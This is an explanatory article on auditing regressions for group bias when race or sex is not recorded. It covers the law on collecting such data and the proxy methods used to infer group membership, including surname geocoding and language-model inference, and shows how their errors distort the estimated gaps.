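# Detecting Group Bias in Regression Audits When the Protected Attribute Is Not Recorded

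## What a regression audit measures and what is lost without group labels

A regression audit is a statistical test for unequal treatment. An auditor takes records of past decisions, such as salaries, loan prices or insurance premiums, and fits an equation that predicts each outcome from the factors that may properly affect it. If members of one group still fare worse on average than other people who match them on those factors, the factors do not explain the gap. Auditors usually define the groups by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination.

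A standard regression audit needs a column that gives each person's group, which many files lack. The law may have barred the company from asking, or the person may have declined to answer. The auditor can then guess each person's group from names and addresses, or look for signs of the groups in the outcomes. Both methods adapt a calculation that is simple when the column is there, so this section explains that case first.

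### The audit with the group on file

Take a firm that sets salaries for new recruits, as Barik and Honorio do in *Fair Sparse Regression with Clustering* (2021). Their model is

y = x·w + γz + e

Here y is a recruit's salary, x is a measure of skill, and w is the amount that one point of skill adds to salary. The label z is +1 for members of one group and −1 for members of the other. The last term, e, is noise, which covers everything else that affects salary. It has an average of zero, a standard deviation of σ, and no connection to skill or group. When there are several allowed factors, x and w become lists, and x·w is the sum of each factor times its coefficient.

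The group gap is the difference in expected salary between two recruits with the same skill but different groups, which is γ − (−γ) = 2γ. In a made-up example, suppose salaries are in thousands of dollars, measured from the firm's average, the skill score has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two groups are equal in size. Let w = 10, γ = 2 and σ = 4. The group gap is then $4,000.

When z is recorded, the auditor regresses salary on skill and group together. Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors, and the coefficient on z is the estimate of γ. If skill and group are unrelated, the standard error of that estimate is about σ/√n for n recruits. For 400 recruits it is 0.2, so a true γ of 2 is ten standard errors from zero. The audit works this well even though the groups overlap a great deal. The separation between them, γ/σ, is only 0.5, and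 many recruits in the disfavoured group earn more than equally skilled recruits in the other.

The meaning of the gap depends on the choice of x. If managers' biased appraisals went into the skill score, controlling for the score hides part of the unfairness. If the auditor leaves out a legitimate factor that differs between the groups, such as years of experience, its effect goes into γ and looks like bias. A gap also does not prove intent, since, as Barik and Honorio point out, a system's designers may produce unequal results without meaning to.

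### Leaving the group out

Now delete the column for z and regress salary on skill alone. The result depends on whether skill and group are related.

Suppose the group labels are not recorded. The estimated coefficient on skill is still right on average, and the group term becomes part of the noise. Each recruit's residual, the actual salary minus the salary that the regression predicts, is now γz + e instead of e. Its variance is σ² + γ², or 16 + 4 = 20, so the standard deviation rises from 4 to about 4.5. An auditor has no reason to find that figure suspicious, because nothing in the file indicates that it should have been 4. The only trace of the gap left in the salary and skill columns is a slight change in the shape of the residuals' distribution, which is now a blend of two overlapping bell curves centred at +2 and −2.

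If skill and group are related, the coefficient on skill goes wrong too. With one factor, the regression slope is Cov(x,y)/Var(x). Putting the model in place of y gives

Cov(x, x·w + γz + e)/Var(x) = w + γ·Cov(x,z)/Var(x)

because the noise has no covariance with skill. Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias. A larger sample does not reduce it.

Let Cov(x,z) = 0.5, with Var(x) = 1 as before. For two groups of equal size, average skill is then +0.5 in the favoured group and −0.5 in the other. The coefficient on skill becomes w + 0.5γ, which is 11 instead of 10. A recruit's residual is γz − 0.5γx + e, which averages γ − 0.25γ = 0.75γ in the favoured group and −0.75γ in the other. The gap in the residuals is therefore 1.5γ, or $3,000, while the true gap is 2γ, or $4,000.

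The coefficient on skill absorbs the missing $1,000. Average salaries in the two groups differ by $14,000, of which $10,000 is due to skill and $4,000 to group. The regression without z attributes $11,000 to skill, which leaves a gap of only $3,000 between the groups' average residuals. An auditor who runs this regression before obtaining the labels and then compares average residuals will therefore report too small a gap. Rerunning the regression with z included corrects this.

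With many factors, the loss depends on how well they jointly predict the group. For groups of equal size, the gap left in the residuals is 2γ(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in z that a regression of z on the factors explains. In the salary example R² is 0.25, so 75% of the gap remains in the residuals. If adding more columns raised R² to 0.81, only 19% would remain. Without z, adding columns may therefore make the gap harder to find.

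This arithmetic underlies what lawyers and computer scientists call redlining, after the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods marked on a map. Suppose the firm adds a neighbourhood score that has no bearing on how well anyone does the job, so its true coefficient is zero. If past salaries carried a group gap and neighbourhoods differ in their mix of groups, a regression without z will give the score a nonzero coefficient. A firm that uses the fitted equation to set the next year's salaries then pays people partly by address, which carries part of the old gap forward without using anyone's group. Barik and Honorio likewise describe how discrimination can continue through correlated attributes after someone has identified and removed the sensitive one.

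Files with hundreds of columns often call for the LASSO, a form of linear regression with a penalty. It minimises the average squared error plus the penalty, which is the sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients multiplied by a number the analyst chooses. The LASSO sets a factor's coefficient to exactly zero unless the factor improves the prediction by more than it adds to the penalty. This gives the analyst a short list of factors that seem to matter. Without z, the neighbourhood score can get onto that list because it helps to predict salaries. Barik and Honorio reject the standard LASSO for this problem because it does not estimate w accurately when z is absent. By the formula above, the inaccuracy is extra noise if the factors are unrelated to group, and a lasting error if they are related. Their own method, discussed later, solves for w and every person's z at once.

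### Why the column is empty

American law generally bars lenders from asking applicants for the group labels that an audit needs. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids creditors to discriminate, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, apart from some listed exceptions. A lender that does not know an applicant's race cannot use it directly, but also cannot check whether its prices differ by race.

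Regulators dealt with the missing labels by inferring borrowers' race from proxies, which are recorded variables, such as surname and address, that carry information about the group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, trace this practice through a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013 and continued until 2016. Critics doubted that such guesses could support cases with so much money at stake. Insurance may be adopting the same practice. Xin and colleagues point to a draft testing framework in Colorado and a circular letter in New York, both of which would involve insurers inferring race where they do not hold it.

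Mortgages are the large exception. A lender must ask for race, ethnicity and sex when someone applies to buy or refinance a main home, and the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires many lenders to report the answers. But the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* provides that applicants "shall be asked but not required" to answer. If they decline, the lender must note them as far as it can from the applicant's appearance or surname. CFPB reporting instructions limit this duty to applications taken in person or by video, so the record stays blank if someone applies by post or through an ordinary web form and doesn't answer. Even the best American lending data therefore mix applicants' own answers with lenders' guesses and missing values.

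Blank answers can bias the audit as well as shrink its sample. If the people who decline to state their group are the ones the lender treats worst, perhaps because they expect bad treatment, a regression on everyone else will understate the gap. An auditor cannot check this from the file alone, because it does not record which group those people belong to.

The smaller exceptions are of limited help. A lender may ask about race or sex to test its own compliance, provided it explains that answering is optional. It may also collect this information for special-purpose credit programmes, which serve disadvantaged borrowers, but a rule of April 2026 stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for them. Lenders to small businesses must in many cases record the race and sex of the owners. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency narrowed that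 duty in May 2026 to core lenders and products and dropped prices and reasons for denial from the data. The reported data would then give an outside auditor of small-business loan prices the owners' group labels, z, but not the prices, y.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless the person gives explicit consent or another exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European employer can audit its pay for a gap between men and women far more easily than for a gap between ethnic groups. Inferring ethnicity from surnames may not avoid the restriction, since the inferred ethnicity may itself count as data that reveal ethnic origin.

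In July 2026, the European Union gave wider permission to process sensitive data for bias detection and correction when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. The changes entered into force on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a* lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Companies that use such systems, and providers and users of other AI systems, may do the same if the possible bias threatens health, safety or fundamental rights or could lead to unlawful discrimination.

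The conditions are strict. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit re-use and access, keep the data from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. The ban on sharing the data seems awkward for outside auditors. Because the company must first rule out other data, better proxy methods weaken the case for collecting the real labels.

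Article 4a only gives permission, and it expressly creates no duty to look for bias for companies outside the high-risk rules. A company that never asked its customers about ethnicity still has to ask them to get the data, and they may refuse. Duties for the high-risk uses in the act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, were due to begin in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

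### Who still has to look

A company's reasons to run an audit depend partly on what it can be liable for. American law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, in which a policy that is neutral on its face harms one group more than another without enough business justification. A regression audit bears directly on disparate impact because it measures an unequal effect, but it is at best circumstantial evidence of intent.

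Federal enforcement of disparate impact has shrunk quickly. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they can. Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* reports that one national bank regulator removed disparate impact from its guidance and suspended its fair-lending examinations until early 2026. The Department of Justice (2025) then removed it from its rules for recipients of federal money, effective 10 December 2025. By July 2026 the departments of the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor had done the same, according to a list by the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

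The turning point for credit was a CFPB rule of 22 April 2026, which removed the "effects test", the basis for disparate-impact claims, from Regulation B and declared that ECOA does not recognise such claims. The rule took effect on 21 July (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance and others had sued in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the written arguments run until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the challengers may well lose there, because ECOA lacks the wording on which courts usually base disparate-impact claims. A second suit followed in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs.

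Housing and employment are different because liability there does not rest on an agency's rule alone. In January, the housing department proposed rescinding its disparate-impact regulation (HUD, 2026). But NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* notes that the Supreme Court upheld such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and rescinding a regulation does not overturn that ruling. In employment, HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Justice Department opinion that the federal guidelines for employers are unlawful. But Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, so workers can still sue.

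The CFPB does not list the ban on asking about race and sex among the provisions it changed in April. American lenders in late 2026 therefore have no easier way to find a gap than they had two years earlier, and they have less legal reason to look for one.

### Detecting a gap, measuring it, labelling people

An auditor without group labels may want to know whether a gap exists, how large it is, or which group each person belongs to. These goals require very different amounts of information, and many disputes about the methods arise because people treat success at one goal as success at another.

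Detecting a gap requires the least information. Suppose the salary file contains surnames, and the auditor assumes that surnames are related to pay only through group. If recruits whose surnames are common in one group have lower residuals on average than everyone else, there is a gap. The auditor only has to know that surnames track group to some degree, not how well, and a larger file can make up for a weak proxy. But the test depends on the assumption about surnames. If they are also related to a legitimate factor that the regression leaves out, the test will find a gap that does not exist.

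To measure the gap, the auditor must also know how often surnames point to the wrong group, and more records may no longer help. A quantity is called identified if unlimited data of the kind available would determine it exactly. Suppose half of the loan applicants in a district belong to each group and the bank approves half of all applications. The bank may be approving everyone in one group and nobody in the other, or it may be approving both groups at the same rate. A million more applications from the same district would leave both possibilities open. Xin and colleagues cite a proof that measures of disparity are generally not identified when the auditor has only proxies for the group. The data can still confine the gap to a range, which is called partial identification.

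Assumptions can sometimes restore identification. If the noise in the salary model follows a bell curve, the residuals are an even blend of two bell curves, and only one combination of γ and σ gives a blend of exactly the observed shape. The usual tool for finding it is the EM algorithm, short for expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. Starting from rough values of w, γ and σ, compute for each recruit the probability of belonging to the favoured group. With equal groups and a residual of r, measured as salary minus x·w, this is 1/(1 + exp(−2γr/σ²)). For γ = 2 and σ = 4, a recruit who earns $4,000 more than skill predicts has a probability of 0.73.
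2. Run the regression again with every recruit entered twice, once as z = +1 with weight 0.73 (or whatever the probability is) and once as z = −1 with the remaining weight. This gives new values of w, γ and σ.

The analyst repeats the steps until the values stop changing. No round makes the fit worse, but the procedure can settle on an answer that is not the best, so analysts usually run it from several different starting values. The result also depends entirely on the bell-curve assumption. Salaries may be lopsided for reasons unrelated to group, or half of the recruits may have had training that nobody recorded, and EM will produce a gap in both cases.

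Labelling individuals is the hardest of the three. If the auditor of the salary file knows the exact values of w, γ and σ, and skill is unrelated to group, the best available guess is that people with positive residuals belong to the favoured group. That guess is wrong whenever a recruit's noise is larger than γ and opposite in direction to the group effect, which happens for about 31 per cent of recruits at a separation of 0.5. Collecting more recruits does not lower this error rate, although 400 recruits were enough to establish the gap beyond reasonable doubt when labels were on file.

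The errors matter if someone acts on the labels. Barik and Honorio suggest correcting a biased file by subtracting γ from the outcome of everyone with z = +1 and adding γ for everyone with z = −1. With correct labels, this closes the gap. But if the auditor wrongly places an underpaid recruit in the favoured group, the correction moves the recruit's salary from an average of $2,000 below the fair level to $4,000 below it. Barik and Honorio also warn that groups found in this way need not match the protected attribute. The procedure separates people who did better than their recorded factors predict from people who did worse. The auditor needs outside evidence to say that the first group are, for instance, men and the second women.

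## Guessing a person's group from name and address

The usual American method for filling in missing race data is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from the racial make-up of people with a given surname and adjusts it for where the person lives. This gives a group probability for each race, which is the estimated chance that the person belongs to it. BISG began in health research. Greengard and Gelman (2024) report in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* that the car-loan case against Ally Bank later relied on it in part and ended in a $98 million settlement.

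### From census tables to a probability

One of the two census tables that BISG needs gives the racial make-up of each common surname. The latest version, in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), covers about 156,600 surnames that each occur at least 100 times. Some surnames indicate a person's group much more clearly than others. 91% of people named Garcia chose Hispanic, according to a Census Bureau release that DRG News (2026) reprinted, but in the 2010 table, 48% of people named Williams were Black and 46% were White.

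The other table counts the members of each race in every small area, such as a city block or a ZIP code. The auditor then does three things:

1. Find P(r | s), the share of people with surname s who belong to race r.
2. Find P(g | r), the share of all members of race r who live in area g.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each race, and divide each product by the sum of the products so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

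In symbols, with the sum running over all races r′, this is Bayes' rule:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s)·P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s)·P(g | r′)

In a made-up country with two groups, A and B, half the people with a certain surname belong to A and half to B. One of them lives in a neighbourhood that houses 3 in every 10,000 members of A and 1 in every 10,000 members of B. Multiplying the surname share by the neighbourhood share gives 0.5 × 0.0003 = 0.00015 for A and 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 for B. The estimated probability that this person belongs to A is A's share of the total, 0.00015/0.00020, or 75%.

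If A is a fifth of the country, only about 43% of the neighbours belong to A, not three-quarters. Combining the surname's 50% directly with the neighbourhood's 43% gives 43%, which is too low because both figures already reflect A's small share of the country, so it is counted twice. BISG avoids this by using the proportion of each group's members who live in the area, rather than the area's group make-up.

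BIFSG, a version that adds first names, multiplies each product by P(f | r), the share of people of race r who have first name f. In the example, the odds that the person is in A are 3 to 1, so a first name twice as common in A as in B raises them to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. First names are especially useful for telling Black and White Americans apart, since the two groups share many surnames. The 2020 census is the first since 1990 with first-name data, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), and the new tables break about 53,600 first names down by race.

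### Two assumptions and how they fail

McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, prove that BISG probabilities are correct if the census tables match the population the auditor is studying and if surname and location are independent within each race, but neither condition holds exactly.

The tables also contain errors. The census misses more people in minority groups, the Census Bureau adds noise to small-area counts to protect privacy, and people move, are born and die after the count. Surname frequencies also change. Newsday reported that Zhang, Liu and Wang were the fastest-growing surnames between 2010 and 2020, so an auditor who uses the 2010 table has outdated figures for those names.

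A worse mismatch arises when the people in the file differ from residents in general, as borrowers and policyholders usually do. For example, Greengard and Gelman report that Hispanic people made up 10.7% of North Carolina's residents in 2020 but only 2.9% of its voter file. BISG with unadjusted tables would therefore overestimate these voters' chance of being Hispanic. McCartan and colleagues advise replacing the national share of each race with its share in the population under study. But a lender that has never asked about race would have to estimate that share from a survey or other outside source.

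Under the independence assumption, a person's surname gives no further clue to where they live once the auditor knows their race. Broad racial categories make this implausible. Greengard and Gelman point out that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. BISG puts both groups in a single "Asian" category. McCartan and colleagues note that Asian Americans named Gupta are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States and to have a higher income. The assumption also fails when relatives share a surname and live near each other.

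To isolate the error caused by the independence assumption, Greengard and Gelman built the BISG tables from Florida's voter file, which records each voter's self-reported race, and applied them to the same voters. The tables therefore matched the population exactly and could not add any error of their own. Statewide, the estimates of the number of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters were all within about 2% of the truth. The county estimates were much worse. BISG underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and in nearly half of all counties it fell short by at least a quarter. Since the statewide Hispanic estimate was slightly too high, overestimates in a few counties must have offset the shortfalls elsewhere.

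### Correcting the totals by raking

Greengard and Gelman's remedy is raking, an old method for making a table agree with known totals. They start with the number of voters that BISG predicts for every combination of surname, county and race. They then scale these numbers to match the voter file's count of voters with each surname in each county and a government survey's count of voters of each race in the state. Scaling to match one set of totals can undo the match with the other, so they repeat the scaling until both match.

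In a test with ordinary census tables, raking cut the average error in the estimated size of each group from 10% to 4% in Florida and from 7% to 3% in North Carolina. It can also change the estimate for a single person a lot. In Spokane County, Washington, where about 2% of residents are Asian, BISG gives someone named Lee a 27% chance of being Asian or a Pacific Islander, while the corrected version, called calibrated BISG, gives 11%. The figures come from the developers' post about their software, *All the little decisions we have to make when developing public facing software* (2025).

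But raking did little to improve accuracy for individual surnames. Greengard and Gelman also measured the error in the predicted racial make-up of each surname in each county. Raking reduced this error only from 0.327 to 0.323 in Florida and did not reduce it at all in North Carolina. In their formula, the only new information about race is the state total, so raking shifts the odds of one race against another by the same factor for every surname and county in the state. It can correct a general tendency to predict too many Asian voters, but it can't account for the Asian residents of one town being mostly Korean.

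### Accuracy by group

Xin and colleagues tested BIFSG on 1,851,858 voters in the 100 North Carolina ZIP codes with the most voters. They gave each voter a proxy label, the race with the highest group probability, and compared it with the race the voter had reported. Overall, 81.4% of the labels matched.

That figure can be broken down by group in two ways. The first is the percentage of people labeled Black by the method who are Black, and the second is the percentage of Black people whom the method labels correctly. Xin and colleagues report only the first, but readers can calculate the second from their counts.

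| Group | Voters who report this group | Share of people predicted to be in the group who are in it | Share of people truly in the group whom the label finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 86.1% | 91.0% |
| Black | 433,825 | 73.9% | 64.7% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 74.0% | 79.5% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 66.7% | 56.9% |
| Other | 54,639 | 20.0% | 13.4% |

Overall accuracy hides these differences because two-thirds of the voters are White. Labelling every voter White would be right 67% of the time but would find no minority voters. BIFSG does far better, but it labels 140,072 Black voters White, nearly a third of the Black voters in the file. It also labels 82,036 White voters Black, which is less than 7% of White voters but 22% of the voters labelled Black.

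The percentage that matters depends on how the labels are used. A regulator who sent refunds to everyone labelled Black would miss 35% of the Black voters in this file, and 26% of the refunds would go to people who are not Black. For an auditor who compares average outcomes between the labelled groups, the mislabelled people in each group matter because they generally shrink the estimated gap.

### What calibration adds

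Much of the error comes from turning probabilities into labels. If 100 people each have a 60% chance of being White and a 40% chance of being Black, labelling each person with the more likely group gives 100 White people and no Black people. Adding up the probabilities gives 60 and 40, which is about right if the probabilities are calibrated. For example, among everyone given a 40% probability of belonging to a group, 40% should belong to it.

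In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) compared the two approaches on Florida's voter file. Using labels overestimated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and underestimated the Black share by 2.2 points. Averaging the same BISG probabilities underestimated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8 points.

A useful method has to be calibrated and also separate people, giving high probabilities to members of a group and low ones to everyone else. If an auditor gave every voter in the North Carolina file the same probabilities, 67% White, 23% Black and so on, the probabilities would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish members of one group from members of another. Calibrated probabilities can also give a wrong estimate of the gap between groups if their errors are related to the outcome.

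### Surnames missing from the census table

The 2020 census recorded 7.8 million different surnames, according to The Journal's *Asian surnames have been the fastest growing in the U.S*, and the published table covers only about 2% of them. These are the common ones, and they account for 90% of the population. For everyone else, standard BISG uses only the racial make-up of the area.

Hispanic people are overrepresented among the tenth whose surnames are unlisted. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, studied two million voters in North Carolina and Florida and found that Hispanic voters made up about 31% of those with unlisted surnames and 10% of those with listed ones. A human reader could easily guess the group from some of the unlisted names, such as Martinez-Vega.

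Dasanaike and Imai's replacement, eBISG, uses a text embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent text. Names with similar spelling or linguistic roots get similar numbers. They turned each surname in the census table into 1,024 numbers and trained a neural network to predict the racial make-up of people with that surname from them. The network can then estimate the make-up for a surname missing from the table, and this estimate replaces the missing entry in Bayes' rule. They also trained a network on full names, using two million voter records from Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina.

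The study measured how well each version estimated the racial make-up of census tracts, which are small neighbourhoods. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, the average error in the Hispanic share was 12.2 percentage points with standard BISG, 9.6 with surname embeddings and 3.0 with full names. For the Black share, the errors were 10.0, 9.6 and 5.3 points. Surname embeddings improved the Black estimates only slightly, as one would expect given how many surnames Black and White families share.

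The gain for a whole file is much smaller, because most people have listed surnames. Across all North Carolina voters, the error in the Black share fell only from 7.9 to 7.5 points. The full-name version may also work less well outside the states that supplied its training data. It reduced the error less for Hispanic voters in Florida, from 8.1 to 5.3 points, which Dasanaike and Imai attribute to the smaller Hispanic population in the training states.

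### Groups with no name table at all

The census name tables do not separate Chinese from Korean Americans, and most countries publish nothing comparable. For such cases Chasalow and colleagues developed ℓBISG, which replaces the table with a list of typical names for each group. An expert can write the lists, or a language model can generate them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Convert every name in the file to an embedding, and train a model to predict from it whether the name belongs on each group's list. This gives scores to names that are on no list.
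2. Sort the names into clusters with similar scores.
3. Compare areas to work out how common each cluster is within each group.
4. Apply Bayes' rule as in BISG, with the cluster in place of the surname.

The third step estimates how common a cluster of names is in each group, without needing to know any individual's group. Suppose one town is 80% group A and another is 20% group A, with everyone else in group B. In the first town 34% of people have names from the cluster, and in the second 16% do. If a is the share of group A with such names in both towns, and b is the share of group B, then 0.8a + 0.2b = 0.34 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.16. The solution is a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, so these names are four times as common in group A as in group B. With many areas, a regression can estimate a and b.

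ℓBISG assumes that each cluster of surnames is equally common among a group's members everywhere. This is weaker than BISG's assumption that each individual surname is equally common among them everywhere. If Hispanic people tend to have Mexican surnames in one county and Cuban surnames in another, BISG's assumption fails, but ℓBISG's can still hold if both kinds of surname fall into the same cluster.

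Chasalow and colleagues tested ℓBISG on a million voters each from Florida and North Carolina, using lists of 1,000 surnames per group from Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash model. ℓBISG nearly matched standard BISG for White voters in both states and for Hispanic voters in Florida. It did worse for Black and Asian voters, partly because of the surname lists. Only 17% of Floridians with a surname on the model's Asian list were Asian, compared with 64% for a list drawn from census data. One reason was the surname Lee, which in Florida most often belongs to White or Black voters.

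Step 3 needs the group make-up of each area. When that is unknown too, ℓBISG can estimate it from the lists, but only by assuming that nobody outside a group has a name on its list. This assumption can be badly wrong. In the 1900 census, only 19% of people with a surname on the Chinese list were Chinese, even after Chasalow and colleagues removed names that also appeared on other groups' lists.

### Asking a language model directly

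A simpler approach is to give a language model a person's name and county and ask it to choose a race from a list. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, tested six models this way on 10,000 voters from each of the same two states, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 83.8% of the time in Florida, compared with 68.2% for BISG. It correctly identified 82% of Black voters, compared with 49% for BISG.

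Those figures somewhat overstate the language model's advantage over BISG. The model was given full names, while BISG used only surnames. Gemini's accuracy was 76.0% when it was given only the surname and county, so first and middle names account for about half of its lead. The balanced sample also puts BISG at a disadvantage, because BISG relies on local racial make-up and the sample deliberately departs from it. Among 1,000 local officials, about 65% of them White, the lead was smaller, with accuracy of 90.4% for the language model and 84.5% for BISG.

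Mistakes about the majority also matter more in a real file than in a balanced sample. Gemini labelled 84.4% of North Carolina's White voters correctly. At that rate, it would misclassify about 193,000 of the White voters in Xin and colleagues' file, whereas BIFSG misclassified about 112,000. The comparison is rough because the samples and categories differ, but it suggests that Gemini's higher score may not carry over to an audit.

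The language model does have one clear advantage over BISG, which tends to mistake Black people in mostly White neighbourhoods for White people. Such neighbourhoods are often richer. Dasanaike found that BISG mislabelled about 40% of Black voters in North Carolina's poorest areas and over 65% in the richest, while Gemini showed no statistically significant trend of this kind. The difference matters in an audit of loans or insurance, where income is likely to affect the outcome too.

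Dasanaike's method returns one label per person and no probability, so the auditor cannot add up probabilities to get better totals. Its accuracy also depends on the wording of the request, ranging from 75.7% to 81.3% across six versions. A company may not want to send its customers' names to an outside server, and a commercial model can change between audits. Dasanaike addressed those last two problems by training a small model on 1,200 of Gemini's labels. The small model can run on an ordinary computer, and it correctly labeled 79.7% of 300 Florida voters, compared with 76.2% for BISG.

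### Attributes that names and addresses do not reveal

A first name is usually a good proxy for sex, and the Census Bureau publishes a table of first names by sex. How well names indicate religion or caste depends on local naming customs. In Dasanaike's tests on Lebanese voters, Gemini identified 97% of Armenian Orthodox people but only 12% of Roman Catholics, which is slightly worse than picking one of the seven sects at random. In India, it identified 97% of landowners from the Scheduled Castes (historically disadvantaged groups) in the state of Bihar, where surnames often indicate caste, but 48% of Scheduled Caste village heads in Rajasthan, where surnames often don't.

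Methods that guess race from name and address also perform very poorly for some racial groups. BIFSG correctly identified only 13% of the North Carolina voters in the "other" category, which includes people of mixed race. In one of Greengard and Gelman's Florida tests, BISG estimated more than twice the true number of American Indian and Alaska Native voters.

Disability and sexual orientation have no usable name or address proxy. The new census name tables cover only race, Hispanic origin and sex, and a larger table would probably not help. Surnames carry information about race because families tend to share both, and first names carry information about sex because parents usually know it when they choose the name. Families don't tend to share sexual orientation or a disability that begins at 50, and parents don't know about either when they name a child.

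An address adds little when a group is small and spread out. If 5% of people have some disability and they are twice as likely as everyone else to live in a certain neighbourhood, a resident's probability of having the disability rises only to about 9.5%. No one in the file would come near 50%, so proxy labels assigned at that cutoff would place nobody in the group.

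## What labelling errors do to the estimated gap

An auditor who has a proxy label for everyone in the file can run the ordinary regression with that label in place of the missing attribute. Because some labels are wrong, each labelled group includes people from both actual groups. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, the estimated gap is too small. If they are related to the outcome, the estimate can be too small or too large, and can show a gap where none exists.

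### Mistakes unrelated to the outcome

Consider one group, whose members have an average outcome of M, and everyone else, whose average is N, both after accounting for the allowed factors. Let P be the share of people labelled as members who are members, and Q the share of people labelled as non-members who are non-members. If mislabelled people do as well on average as the rest of their true group, the people labelled as members average P·M + (1 − P)·N, and the people labelled as non-members average (1 − Q)·M + Q·N. Subtracting the second average from the first gives

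estimated gap = (P + Q − 1)·(M − N)

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, credits this result to a 1973 paper by Aigner. Statisticians call the shrinkage attenuation.

Suppose a file contains 200 members and 800 non-members, and the auditor labels 150 of the members and 40 of the non-members as members. Of the 1,000 labels, 910 (91%) are right. But only 150 of the 190 people labelled as members belong to the group, so P is 0.789. Of the 810 people labelled as non-members, 760 are non-members, so Q is 0.938. The multiplier is 0.789 + 0.938 − 1, or about 0.73, so a true gap of 10 is estimated as about 7.3.

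The estimated gap shrinks much more when the group is small. Suppose the method still finds three-quarters of members and mislabels 5% of non-members, but only 20 of the 1,000 people are members. It then labels 15 members correctly and 49 non-members as members. Overall accuracy rises to almost 95%, yet fewer than a quarter of the people labelled as members belong to the group, and the estimated gap falls to 2.3.

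Collecting more records doesn't help, because P and Q stay the same. The standard error shrinks, so the auditor becomes more confident in the wrong number. An auditor who knows P and Q from another source can divide the estimate by P + Q − 1, which turns 7.3 back into 10. The division enlarges the random error in the same proportion, and the correction only works if the mistakes are unrelated to the outcome.

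### Several groups and a study of car insurance

With more than two groups, the estimated gap depends on which groups are mistaken for which. Xin and colleagues show that the expected outcome for each proxy group is an average of the true groups' outcomes, weighted by each true group's share of the proxy group. This usually narrows the gaps between groups, but it can also create a gap between two groups with equal outcomes. Suppose White and Asian borrowers pay the same price and Hispanic borrowers pay 10 more. If a fifth of the people labelled Asian are Hispanic and everyone labelled White is White, the auditor will estimate that Asian borrowers pay 2 more than White borrowers.

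Xin and colleagues measured the effect by attaching car-insurance premiums to the North Carolina voters described in the previous section. Voters who reported their race as Black had an average monthly premium $2.655 higher than those who reported it as White. Other groups also paid more than White voters.

To isolate the effect of mixing, they replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's reported race and then compared the proxy groups. By their counts, about 74% of the people labelled Black were Black and 22% were White, so this group's average was 2.084 above that of White voters, compared with 2.655 for voters who reported being Black. Among those labelled White, 11% were Black and a few belonged to other groups, so their average was 0.372 above that of White voters. The gap between the two proxy groups was therefore 1.712, which means that mixing alone reduces the estimated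 Black–White gap by more than a third.

But when they compared the actual premiums in the file across the proxy groups, the gap was 3.421, 29% larger than the gap with reported race. Mixing lowered the estimate by 0.94, and something else raised it by 1.71.

### Mistakes that follow neighbourhoods

The rise comes from labelling errors that are related to the premium. Methods such as BISG tend to miss minority members who live among the majority and to mislabel majority members who live among the minority. If majority and minority neighbourhoods also differ in income or price, the mislabelled people are not typical of their groups.

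In the file of 1,000 people, this can reverse the shrinkage. Suppose pay averages 90 for the 200 members and 100 for the 800 non-members. Suppose also that the 50 members the auditor misses live in richer areas and average 96, while the other 150 average 88. The 40 non-members labelled as members live in poorer areas and average 92, so the other non-members average about 100.4. The people labelled as members then average 88.8, and those labelled as non-members average 100.1. The estimated gap is 11.3, although the true gap is still 10 and 91% of the labels are right.

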